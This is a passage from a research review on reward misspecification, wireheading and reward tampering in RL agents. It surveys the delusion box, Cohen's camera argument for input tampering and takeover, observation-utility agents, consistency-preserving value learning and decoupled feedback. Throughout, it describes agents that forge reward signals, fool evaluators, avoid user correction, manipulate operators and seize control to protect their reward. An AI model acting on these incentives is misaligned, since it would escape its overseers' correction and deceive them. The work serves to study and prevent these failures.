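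The reasons contracts have gaps also apply to reward functions. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and trying to takes time and money. A contract can't usefully depend on facts a court can't verify, just as a reward function can't depend on something engineers don't know how to make a machine learn. People also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". One of their examples, which resembles the dog's lap, is a program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It drove in circles around the targets without finishing the race.

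Omissions are harder to spot in a reward function than in a contract. A reader can see that a contract doesn't mention hurricanes, but a reward function whose author forgot about lava looks the same as one whose author deliberately gave lava a weight of zero.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. A human cleaner whose contract mentions only a clean kitchen still knows not to throw out the family's heirlooms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can supply such implied terms.

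They also point out that an employee has their own interests, so the contract has to describe the work and give the employee a reason to do it. A designer, by contrast, can in principle give a machine the designer's own goal, in which case the reward function only has to describe that goal. But if the machine optimises the function as written, every error in the description creates a conflict of interest between the machine and the designer.

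### Assuming too much about the teacher

A learner can also read too much into what people do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and watches a person to find out whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass. The robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. That probability falls to one third if the robot assumes the person is just going somewhere, but to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. If the robot makes the second assumption and grass is in fact allowed, it may never find out that it was wrong.

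Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for tasks in which the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Let $H_T$ be a person who teaches and $H_L$ one who simply does the task, and let $R_T$ and $R_L$ be the robots that respond best to each of them. Then

$$U(H_T, R_T) \ge U(H_T, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_T)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best match for the person it assumes. The middle one holds because, by assumption, teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it. Mistaking an ordinary walker for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as the opposite mistake.

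The theorem still favours $R_T$ when people are teaching. Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people who had walked through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them knowing that a learner would watch. The robots had to infer which colours lost the walker points. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the teaching robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the shortfall.

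This is consistent with the dog experiments, in which learners that assumed the trainer was communicating did better than a learner that treated feedback as payoff and inferred nothing about the trainer's aims. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers an objective from people's actions, but doesn't assume that they chose those actions to inform it. Their data also come from demonstrations, so they don't show how strongly a learner should assume that praise is meant to inform it.

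The same risk arises with language. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) note that a speaker who cares only about the listener's next choice may do best to exaggerate, for instance by overstating the value of spotted mushrooms when the best one in view has spots. A listener who takes this as advice for a whole season overgeneralises, and in their simulations did worse than one who took the words literally. They address this by making the listener uncertain about both the rewards and $H$, how far ahead the speaker was thinking, so that it considers $H$ before applying the advice elsewhere.

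## Whether wireheading follows from the meaning of reward

A learner that misunderstands its trainer still depends on the trainer for feedback. An agent that simply maximises points can do without the trainer once it has another way to get them, and several researchers expect a capable agent of this kind to wirehead. Their argument has three premises:

- The agent does whatever it expects to bring the most reward.
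- It can find a way to control the reward signal.
- Controlling the signal brings more reward than doing the task.

If all three are true, the agent wireheads. Only the premise about maximising reward belongs to the signal reading, while the others depend on the agent's abilities and surroundings. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a point whenever its button is pressed. The owner presses it after the robot scrubs, but forgets one evening in ten, while the robot can press it every evening. Over thirty evenings, scrubbing earns 27 points on average and pressing earns 30. But if the owner would notice the dirty kitchen and unplug the robot after ten evenings, pressing earns only 10, so scrubbing is better for the robot.

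So the signal reading alone doesn't make the robot wirehead. But under that reading, the robot's only possible reason to avoid the button is that pressing it would mean fewer points in the long run.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what happens when an agent can rewrite its own inputs. They placed a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program for the box. If the world sends the observation $o^e$ and the agent has programmed the box with the function $d$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. The box initially passes everything on unchanged.

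They considered four agents, all modelled on AIXI. The agents differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
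| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | How much it has ruled out about its environment | Avoids using it constantly |

Ring and Orseau calculated how sure the reinforcement learner must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, since it brings a reward of 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if we generously assume perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

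$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure. If honest work brought 1 at every step, using the box could not increase the agent's reward.

The goal seeker may use the box at a much lower probability, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If cleaning the kitchen takes ten steps, but a sequence of three observations is enough to count as a clean kitchen, the goal seeker uses the box once it gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

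The goal seeker receives no reward signal. It has a fixed goal, but the goal concerns what it sees, and the box can show it anything. Designers therefore can't prevent this behaviour just by replacing reward with a utility function. It also matters whether the function applies to the world or to the agent's view of it.

The knowledge seeker tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about what lies behind the box from output it has programmed into the box itself, so it has to keep observing the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, their argument shows only that the agent would keep investigating the kitchen, not that it would clean the kitchen as its owner wants.

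They also considered agents whose own code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learner either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that can only produce a reward of 0. The best policy is then to set the box to 1 and protect the code, so the agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already learned enough about the box to use it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such a mechanism. Cohen explains their argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

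Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the computer passes the result to an agent as its reward. The reward function contains no mistake, because the number on the box is always correct.

After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't distinguish between the models. But the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward. This refutes the distal model, so the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

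Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal model and how far ahead it plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6 while the agent works, and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the experiment. If the proximal model is right, the agent can use paper to raise its reward by 0.4 at every later step. An agent that gives this model a probability of 1% expects to gain $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$ per later step, so the experiment is worthwhile if more than 150 steps remain. If the agent thinks the probability is one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion steps must remain. These figures leave out the risk that someone notices the paper and switches the agent off.

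The full argument rests on six assumptions, and each can fail.

| Assumption | A case in which it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A system trained for one narrow task may never need to |
| It plans rationally and takes account of the value of information | A very pessimistic planner may avoid untried actions |
| It does not find the proximal model vastly less plausible from the start | A chess program can explain its rewards much more simply by the rules of chess than by a computer on Earth |
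| Experiments cost little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards loses much of what it cares about |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of the signal | Engineers may seal the agent off from the outside world |
| It can beat people who try to stop it | It may be no more capable than they are |

Designers might try to rule out the proximal model by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the proximal model too implausible to consider, and would like researchers to investigate this.

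One of the interviewers asked why an agent clever enough to take over the world wouldn't simply alter its own memory to show the maximum reward. Cohen replied that this would work only until somebody shut the agent down, so it would also have to secure its computer. Even an agent that is almost certain to keep its reward can gain a little by using more resources to protect it from threats such as comets. Like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, it would devote itself to staying in control once its reward reached the maximum. Cohen does not expect other advanced AI systems to prevent this if they are also reward maximisers, because the agent could offer them permanent control of their own rewards.

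The experiment with the paper shows which number reaches the computer, but not which number the designers care about. An agent that treats reward as evidence could accept the result and conclude that the camera is misreporting the number on the box. It would conclude that it should maximise what the camera sees only if it already had the goal of maximising whatever number arrives, so the argument up to this point depends on the signal reading.

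Cohen also argues more broadly that an agent that has to discover its task as it goes along must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with the physical source of those observations. This is Cohen's reply to the view that trained agents need not want reward, but it also challenges the idea that evidential agents have no reason to wirehead. An agent that doesn't value the reward number for its own sake still has a reason to interfere with it if it expects a better score after changing the evidence.

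### Escapes that keep the reward signal

Several of Cohen's proposals leave the agent maximising reward but try to make one of the other premises false. A *myopic* agent, which considers only the next hour's reward, might not have time to take over anything. But if it can stop the clock that ends the hour, it may have more time than its designers intended.

Another proposal is to seal the agent in a room with its human operator and have it care only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. The agent can only display text to the operator. If the engineering works, it cannot affect the outside world during the period it cares about. Cohen accepts that it might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but does not expect it to plan anything for after the operator has left.

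Cohen has also worked on pessimistic agents, which judge each course of action by the worst prediction among plausible models of the world. For a radically new action, some plausible model will probably predict a low reward, so the agent sticks to familiar behaviour. Cohen's agent is pessimistic about which rewards will arrive, whereas the robot that avoided lava planned for the worst case about what its designer wanted.

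### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Other researchers change what the agent maximises. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) treats the delusion box as a precise analogue of an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current to the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard instead calculates utility from the agent's model of the world. The utility of a kitchen robot of this kind would depend on whether its model shows grease on the tiles, and neither the button nor the delusion box removes grease.

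Hibbard uses the same idea to explain why someone might refuse to try methamphetamine. Using their model of the world, the person predicts that addiction would change their motives, so that they would no longer value their health or family. This outcome is bad by their current values, even if they would enjoy it once it happened.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this kind of agent. A utility agent with utility function $u$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest

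$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability, according to the agent, that action $a$ leads to state $s$. The reward signal doesn't appear in the formula. They compare this agent to someone who refuses to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter.

The formula does not prevent every kind of wireheading, because the state of the world includes the robot's own wiring. If $u$ gives 1 to any state in which the robot's receiver registers a point, the utility agent will press the button. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for utility functions that ignore the condition of the reward channel. Writing $u$ is also hard when it must express a goal such as making people happy, and harder when the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers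 can't read. The agent also needs an accurate model of the world, though Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have more serious problems than wireheading. For example, if Hibbard mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he could kill himself trying to dry his hair.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain a related proposal by Daniel Dewey. They start with programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. Demski and Garrabrant expect AIXI to try to take control of the button, because this brings more reward than working out what the programmers want. Building the button into the agent doesn't solve the problem. Even an intelligent device that works out what people want and punishes attempts to modify it becomes an obstacle between the agent and its reward.

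Dewey's *observation-utility* agent instead imagines the outcome of each plan and scores it with the evaluator as it is now. Suppose one plan is to scrub the kitchen, and another is to leave it dirty and rewire the evaluator to give out 100 points. A reward maximiser predicts 1 point from scrubbing and 100 from rewiring. Dewey's agent scores both outcomes with its current evaluator, which gives the clean kitchen 1 and the dirty kitchen 0.

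Demski and Garrabrant write that after this change "the problem vanishes". The agent does lose its reason to rewire the evaluator, but it might still deceive the evaluator. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker also judges futures by a fixed function, and it uses the delusion box because that function depends only on observations. Similarly, if a kitchen robot's evaluator scores camera images, the robot can get full marks from its current evaluator by hanging a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of the camera.

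A designer could also let the evaluator take the robot's actions into account, as in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, where the utility function covers the whole history. Such a function could give a low score to any history in which the robot hung a photograph over its lens, but the designer would have to anticipate this trick and every other one the robot might discover.

Demski and Garrabrant focus on how hard it is to specify the utility function. An observation-utility agent can learn it over time, like Dewey's value learner. But to learn what people want, the agent has to recognise them, and a good but imperfect object recogniser could bring wireheading back. An agent that recognises people correctly may still try to change what they want.

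### Learning the goal from the signal

With *value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter tried to combine the ease of giving rewards with a goal that concerns the world. The principal has a utility function $u^*$ that the agent does not know. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$. The principal sees the state and gives the intended reward $u^*(s)$, but the agent receives only the observed reward $r$, which its action may have corrupted.

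The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts what will happen, including the probability $B(r \mid s)$ of receiving reward $r$ in state $s$. If the agent has jammed its sensor so that it always shows 1, $B$ takes this into account. $C$ concerns what the principal wants. It starts with a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions, and updates it with the likelihood

$$C(r \mid s, u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(s) = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

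This likelihood treats every reward as exactly what the principal meant to send, even if the sensor has jammed. To value an action, the agent needs a score for each state $s$ in which a reward $r$ might arrive. It gets this by averaging over the utility functions, using its updated beliefs:

$$\hat u(s, r) = \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

The value of the action is the expected score:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\hat u(s, r)$$

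So the agent predicts the state and the reward, works out what it would believe about the principal after receiving that reward, and scores the state by those later beliefs.

It looks as if this agent cares about the world and only learns from the signal. But look at the score $\hat u(s, r)$. Once a reward $r$ arrives in state $s$, the likelihood eliminates every utility function that doesn't give $s$ exactly the value $r$. All the remaining functions give it the value $r$, so their average is also $r$. Replacing the score with $r$ leaves

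$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,r$$

which is the expected reward. The evidential agent therefore gives every action the same value as a reward maximiser does, and wireheads in the same situations.

In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions:

| | Probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
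| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. But the agent can lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only $u_2$, so the agent foresees that it will then be certain that the principal wanted it to lose. It scores this plan as $0 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = 1$, which is more than the 0 it would get from the neutral position. The agent jams the sensor to create false evidence that its goal was the one that is easier to satisfy, not because it values the reward for its own sake.

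Armstrong had already pointed out that learning values differs from learning facts, because an agent already has some values while it is learning others, and these can affect how willing it is to learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, considers agents that learn their reward function and optimise for it at the same time. The pitfalls it lists include an agent deliberately manipulating the learning process and an agent refusing to learn.

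### The consistency condition

Everitt and Hutter's solution makes use of the disagreement between the two sets of beliefs. After a loss with a jammed sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, because the agent knows what the sensor will show. $C$ gives it only 1/3, the probability that the principal likes losing. They restrict the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions, for which

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

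for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to. This rules out jamming the sensor at 1 after a loss. If the agent loses with a working sensor, both sets of beliefs give −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, so that action remains available.

Under this condition, the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the principal in a direction of its choosing. Take any utility function $u$. Since $B$ and $C$ agree about the rewards, Bayes' rule gives, for each reward,

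$$B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = C(r \mid s, u)\,C(u)$$

If we add up both sides over all rewards, the left side becomes the average later probability of $u$, and the right side becomes its present probability, $C(u)$, because the likelihoods for a single utility function add up to 1. Everitt and Hutter adapted this requirement from Armstrong's work. They compare it to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

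Their main theorem follows. For every permitted action, the value becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward has disappeared, and the agent scores each state by what it currently believes about the principal. Losing, which was worth 1 with a jammed sensor, is now worth $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

$B$ and $C$ have to agree exactly. Suppose the agent could swap the signals, so that −1 arrives as 1 and 1 as −1. After a loss, it would expect a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and by the original formula losing would be worth $\tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$. Everitt and Hutter say this swap is permitted in their example, but it violates their definition, because a reward of 1 has a probability of only 1/3 under $C$. If the two utility functions had equal priors, the swap would satisfy the definition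 but give the agent no advantage.

Giving the agent the final formula directly would cause problems. If $C(u)$ never changed, the agent would never learn. If the designers updated it after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at every step, so the agent would have a reason to prevent the next update. The consistency-preserving agent has no such reason to avoid learning, because it aims at whatever it will believe after seeing the evidence.

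The agent can check an action by comparing two probabilities, so it also does not need a list of forbidden tricks. This check works even if nobody can tell from the agent's internal state whether its sensor is working.

### The test and the missing prior

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of every reward, always show −3 or always show 3. The agents could go directly to any state, and there were ten possible utility functions. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the consistency-preserving agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor.

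The experiment confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The agents already had an accurate model of how every state affected the sensor. The experimenters also told the consistency-preserving agent about two states in which the sensor definitely worked, and it used these to derive its prior over utility functions.

A real designer would need a source for this prior, which has to match the agent's predictions of reward in every state where the signal is honest. Otherwise, the comparison will not distinguish mistaken beliefs from tampering. For example, if $B$ gives the principal's approval a probability of 0.34 in some honest state and $C$ gives it 0.33, the exact condition forbids an honest action.

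In the toy world, the agent found the prior by solving equations. In a state with a working sensor, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total prior probability of the utility functions that give the state that value. One state provides at most seven equations, one for each possible reward, so the agent needs at least two states to find the ten unknown probabilities. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to proceed when there are infinitely many utility functions or when no prior fits exactly, how much approximation the theorem allows, and how to extend it from one action to a sequence.

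The choice of candidate utility functions matters too. Suppose one candidate values a state by the reward the agent receives there. It is consistent with every signal, genuine or forged, so no reward can be evidence against it. In the kitchen example, this candidate would be the hypothesis that the owner wants the robot to receive points. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a small enough prior probability might keep such candidates harmless, or that designers could exclude utility functions that depend on the condition of the sensor.

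### When evidence looks forged to the agent

De Font-Reaulx infers that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead. Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained chess agent also treats reward as evidence, but it wireheads because it uses a different likelihood.

Suppose the chess agent's likelihood accounts for the jammed sensor. A reward of 1 is then certain whether the principal likes losing or hates it, so observing that reward leaves the probabilities at 1/3 and 2/3. Losing with a jammed sensor is worth −1/3, the same as losing with a working one, so the agent can still jam the sensor but gains nothing by it.

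A likelihood that only half recognises the forgery may not be enough. Let $q$ be the probability that the likelihood gives to the sensor still working, although the agent's predictions correctly say that a 1 will arrive. After that 1, the agent's probability that the principal likes losing is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + (2/3)(1-q)} = \frac{1}{3-2q}$$

If $q = 0.9$, this is about 0.83, and the forged loss scores about 0.67. The agent prefers forging to the honest move whenever $q$ is above one half.

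This can happen only because the agent predicts the signal with one model and interprets it with another. If it used the same probabilities for both, its average later belief about the principal would equal its present belief, as long as the choice of action is not itself evidence of what the principal wants. The sandwich drone that writes "home" in its customer's calendar makes the same mistake as the chess agent. When planning, it knows that it will write the entry, but afterwards it treats the entry as evidence about the customer.

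Everitt and Hutter considered an agent with a single consistent model that includes the ways each state can distort the reward. They expected such an agent to pursue the intended reward and probably to solve wireheading directly, but feared that in most settings the distortions would be too hard to specify. They expected the same wireheading problem in agents that learn from people's actions or advice instead of rewards, since an agent can tamper with these observations too.

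Consistency also can't help with a distortion that is missing from the agent's model. Suppose the kitchen robot leaves crumbs on the floor, and a mouse comes for them and shorts the wire, which gives the robot a point. If the robot's model doesn't include mice, it may conclude that its owner likes crumbs and put some out every evening. It would then collect points for dirtying the kitchen, even though its beliefs may be perfectly consistent and it isn't trying to deceive itself.

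## Tampering with the reward function or the feedback

A robot that puts out crumbs for the mouse collects points that its owner never meant to give. Everitt and colleagues argue that a standard Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent has tampered. In that model, scrubbing the floor and spreading crumbs on it each lead to a state with a reward of 1. Nothing in the model marks the wire as part of the reward mechanism, or the mouse as an improper way of using it.

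To define tampering, they distinguish the *implemented* reward function, the rule actually running, from the intended one. The user assumes that the two will match, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. For example, the robot's owner might assume that only a human presses the button and that nothing shorts the wire. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

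By this definition the robot with the crumbs is tampering, even if it has never noticed the mouse. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) admit in *REALab* that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. The robot that bins the heirloom pan breaks none of the conditions but exploits a bad rule, which Everitt and colleagues call gaming. The line between gaming and tampering depends on what people have decided to treat as the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls a similar boundary, between a flawed reward and a badly constrained environment, "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints specify the task together.

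### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a gridworld where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended weights are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the agent starts with these weights reversed. If it walks past the user, the user corrects them. Two other squares are switches, and stepping on either one flips one of the weights between 1 and −1. The user assumes that the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on the switches.

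Suppose the gridworld contains one rock and one diamond. The last column of the table shows the reward at each later step, calculated with the intended weights.

| Agent | What it does | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both weights to 1 and gathers both objects | 0 |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers the rock | −1 |
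| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Walks past the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Learns the intended reward directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Uses the function a safe policy would have produced | Predicts the user's correction and gathers the diamond | 1 |

The standard agent receives 2 points a step for a result that is worth nothing to the user. Everitt and colleagues analyse its incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For the standard agent, one such chain runs through the objects in the goal area, as the user would like, and another runs through the weights.

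A chain of arrows shows only that an agent could have a reason to tamper. As with wireheading, the agent has one only if tampering brings more reward than doing the task as intended.

### Keeping the current function

One way to break the chain through the weights is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function, as Dewey's observation-utility agent does. At step $k$ it maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_k)$ rather than $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_t)$, which scores each state by the weights in force at the time. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. In the gridworld, such an agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond switch, because it scores the resulting diamonds with its current weight of −1.

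However, the agent may act on different weights tomorrow. If it meets the user today, it will later push the rock back out of the goal area, which is bad by today's weights. An agent that plans for this keeps away from the user. This is tampering even though the agent never touches a switch, because it breaks the condition that the agent won't avoid correction.

Everitt and colleagues prove, under three assumptions, that this agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The function must not directly affect the rest of the world or carry information about what the world will do next, and the rewards must depend on the state of the world, not on which function is in force. These assumptions can fail. If other agents can read the function and cooperate only with agents that have a suitable one, the agent may change its function to win their cooperation. It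 may also change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

An agent can instead plan as if it would keep its present goal forever, even though it won't. It then has no reason to resist correction, and it doesn't need the assumption about information. But it has no reason to seek correction either. In the gridworld, the user happens to stand on the agent's direct route from its starting point to the objects. If the user stood in a far corner, the same agent would never get its weights corrected and would gather the rock.

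An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function also wouldn't protect it from accidents, whereas an agent that plans for changes would. Designers therefore have to decide whether they worry more about accidental changes or about an agent that resists deliberate ones. They may make this choice without realising it when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action next, may naturally ignore later changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally plan for them.

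### Learning the intended function

The direct learner treats whatever the user does as evidence of the intended weights, and it cannot change those weights. Under assumptions much like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Such influence is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user.

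The direct learner ignores any update it considers uninformative. It is right to do so if a mouse caused the update, but wrong if it has misunderstood the user. Like other agents that treat reward as evidence, it also needs a likelihood from its designer.

The counterfactual agent, which does not need a likelihood, works out which reward function it would have by now if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy from the start. In the gridworld, that policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user responds, it can predict that the user would have corrected the weights, and it uses the corrected weights whatever its actual ones are. This requires the user to respond in stable ways that the agent can learn, and to do so in the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

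With this design, however, the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the kitchen robot breaks a vase, and the owner adds a penalty for carrying fragile things. If the safe policy is to stand in the hall, a robot following it would not have broken the vase, so the owner would not have added the penalty. The robot therefore leaves the penalty out of its calculations and picks up the next vase.

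Both designs need a lot of computation, but they let an agent plan for several possible corrections before any arrives. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this foresight with the other approach, so that the agent would learn the intended function but plan as if nobody would ever change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch the agent off without resistance.

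### Fooling the function

An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function's only input is the four squares in the agent's view. The agent can stick a picture of a diamond on its own lens by visiting a certain square. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. Using the current reward function doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't help with the photograph of a clean kitchen.

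The definition of tampering has to change slightly for this case. A camera with a picture stuck to its lens still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture changes how the camera's image relates to the diamonds. Some changes of this kind are harmless, such as those that occur when the agent turns its head, so someone has to specify which ones the user accepts.

Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to everything the agent has done and seen could solve the problem. In the gridworld, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping, which puts the diamond in the goal area. But anyone who knew enough to write this function could program the route directly.

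Hibbard's more practical proposal is to score the agent's model of the world. An agent that remembers sticking a picture on its lens doesn't believe it has found a diamond. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs, and their format may change. Suppose the agent records 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version of its model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist updates to its model, just as the agent in the first gridworld avoided the user.

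### When any reward might be wrong

All these designs assume that the agent knows a good deal about how its reward can go wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that don't. In their model, a corruption function $C_s$ may distort the intended reward in each state $s$, so that the agent observes

$$r(s) = C_s\big(r^*(s)\big)$$

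In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. The true rewards may match these observations or be reversed. If the robot spends a share $x$ of its time in the shower, it loses $1-x$ per step in the first case and $x$ in the second. Whatever $x$ is, at least one of these losses is ½ or more, and the maximum possible loss is 1.

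The general theorem uses the same idea. Every possible world has a mirror world in which the true rewards are $1 - r^*(s)$ and a different corruption produces identical observations. An agent behaves the same way in both, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Without further assumptions, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.

Treating the reward as evidence doesn't remove the problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues constructed a case in which corruption affects at most two states, the agent can move freely and high true rewards are common. A Bayesian agent that aims for the true reward can still lose $1 - 1/n$ per step, as much as a reward maximiser, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With six such states, the loss is 0.83 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent can't find out which states are corrupt,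 so it settles in the state whose reading looks best.

The problem arises because the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *decoupled* feedback, which tells the agent about states other than the one it is in. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms distorts its feedback. If it learns about each room only from inside, and observes 0 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, then both readings could be right, the hall could be worth 1, or the kitchen could be worth 0. If it gets the same feedback in both rooms, that the hall is worth 0 and the kitchen 1, it can be sure that these values are correct, because they could be wrong only if both rooms distorted the feedback.

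More generally, if at most $q$ states distort feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward by getting feedback about it in one state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote of the feedback from more than $2q$ states. With two bad rooms, feedback from five rooms is enough, since at least three of the reports will be correct. Stories could provide such feedback, because people can tell them anywhere, and so could a supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. But the vote works only if the errors depend on where the robot is, because a supervisor who is mistaken about the shower will give the same wrong feedback in every room.

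### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a learning algorithm. At each step the agent chooses one action to take and independently chooses another to ask about. The supervisor states how much they approve of the action the agent asked about, taking its long-term effects into account, and the agent learns only from that answer.

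Suppose the owner's approval is 1 for scrubbing and 0 for pressing the button, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback. If the robot gets feedback on the action it takes, it receives 1 for scrubbing and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose it instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it presses the button half the time. The feedback then averages $1 + 5 = 6$ when it asks about scrubbing and $0 + 5 = 5$ when it asks about pressing. The button inflates both averages equally, so scrubbing stays ahead by 1.

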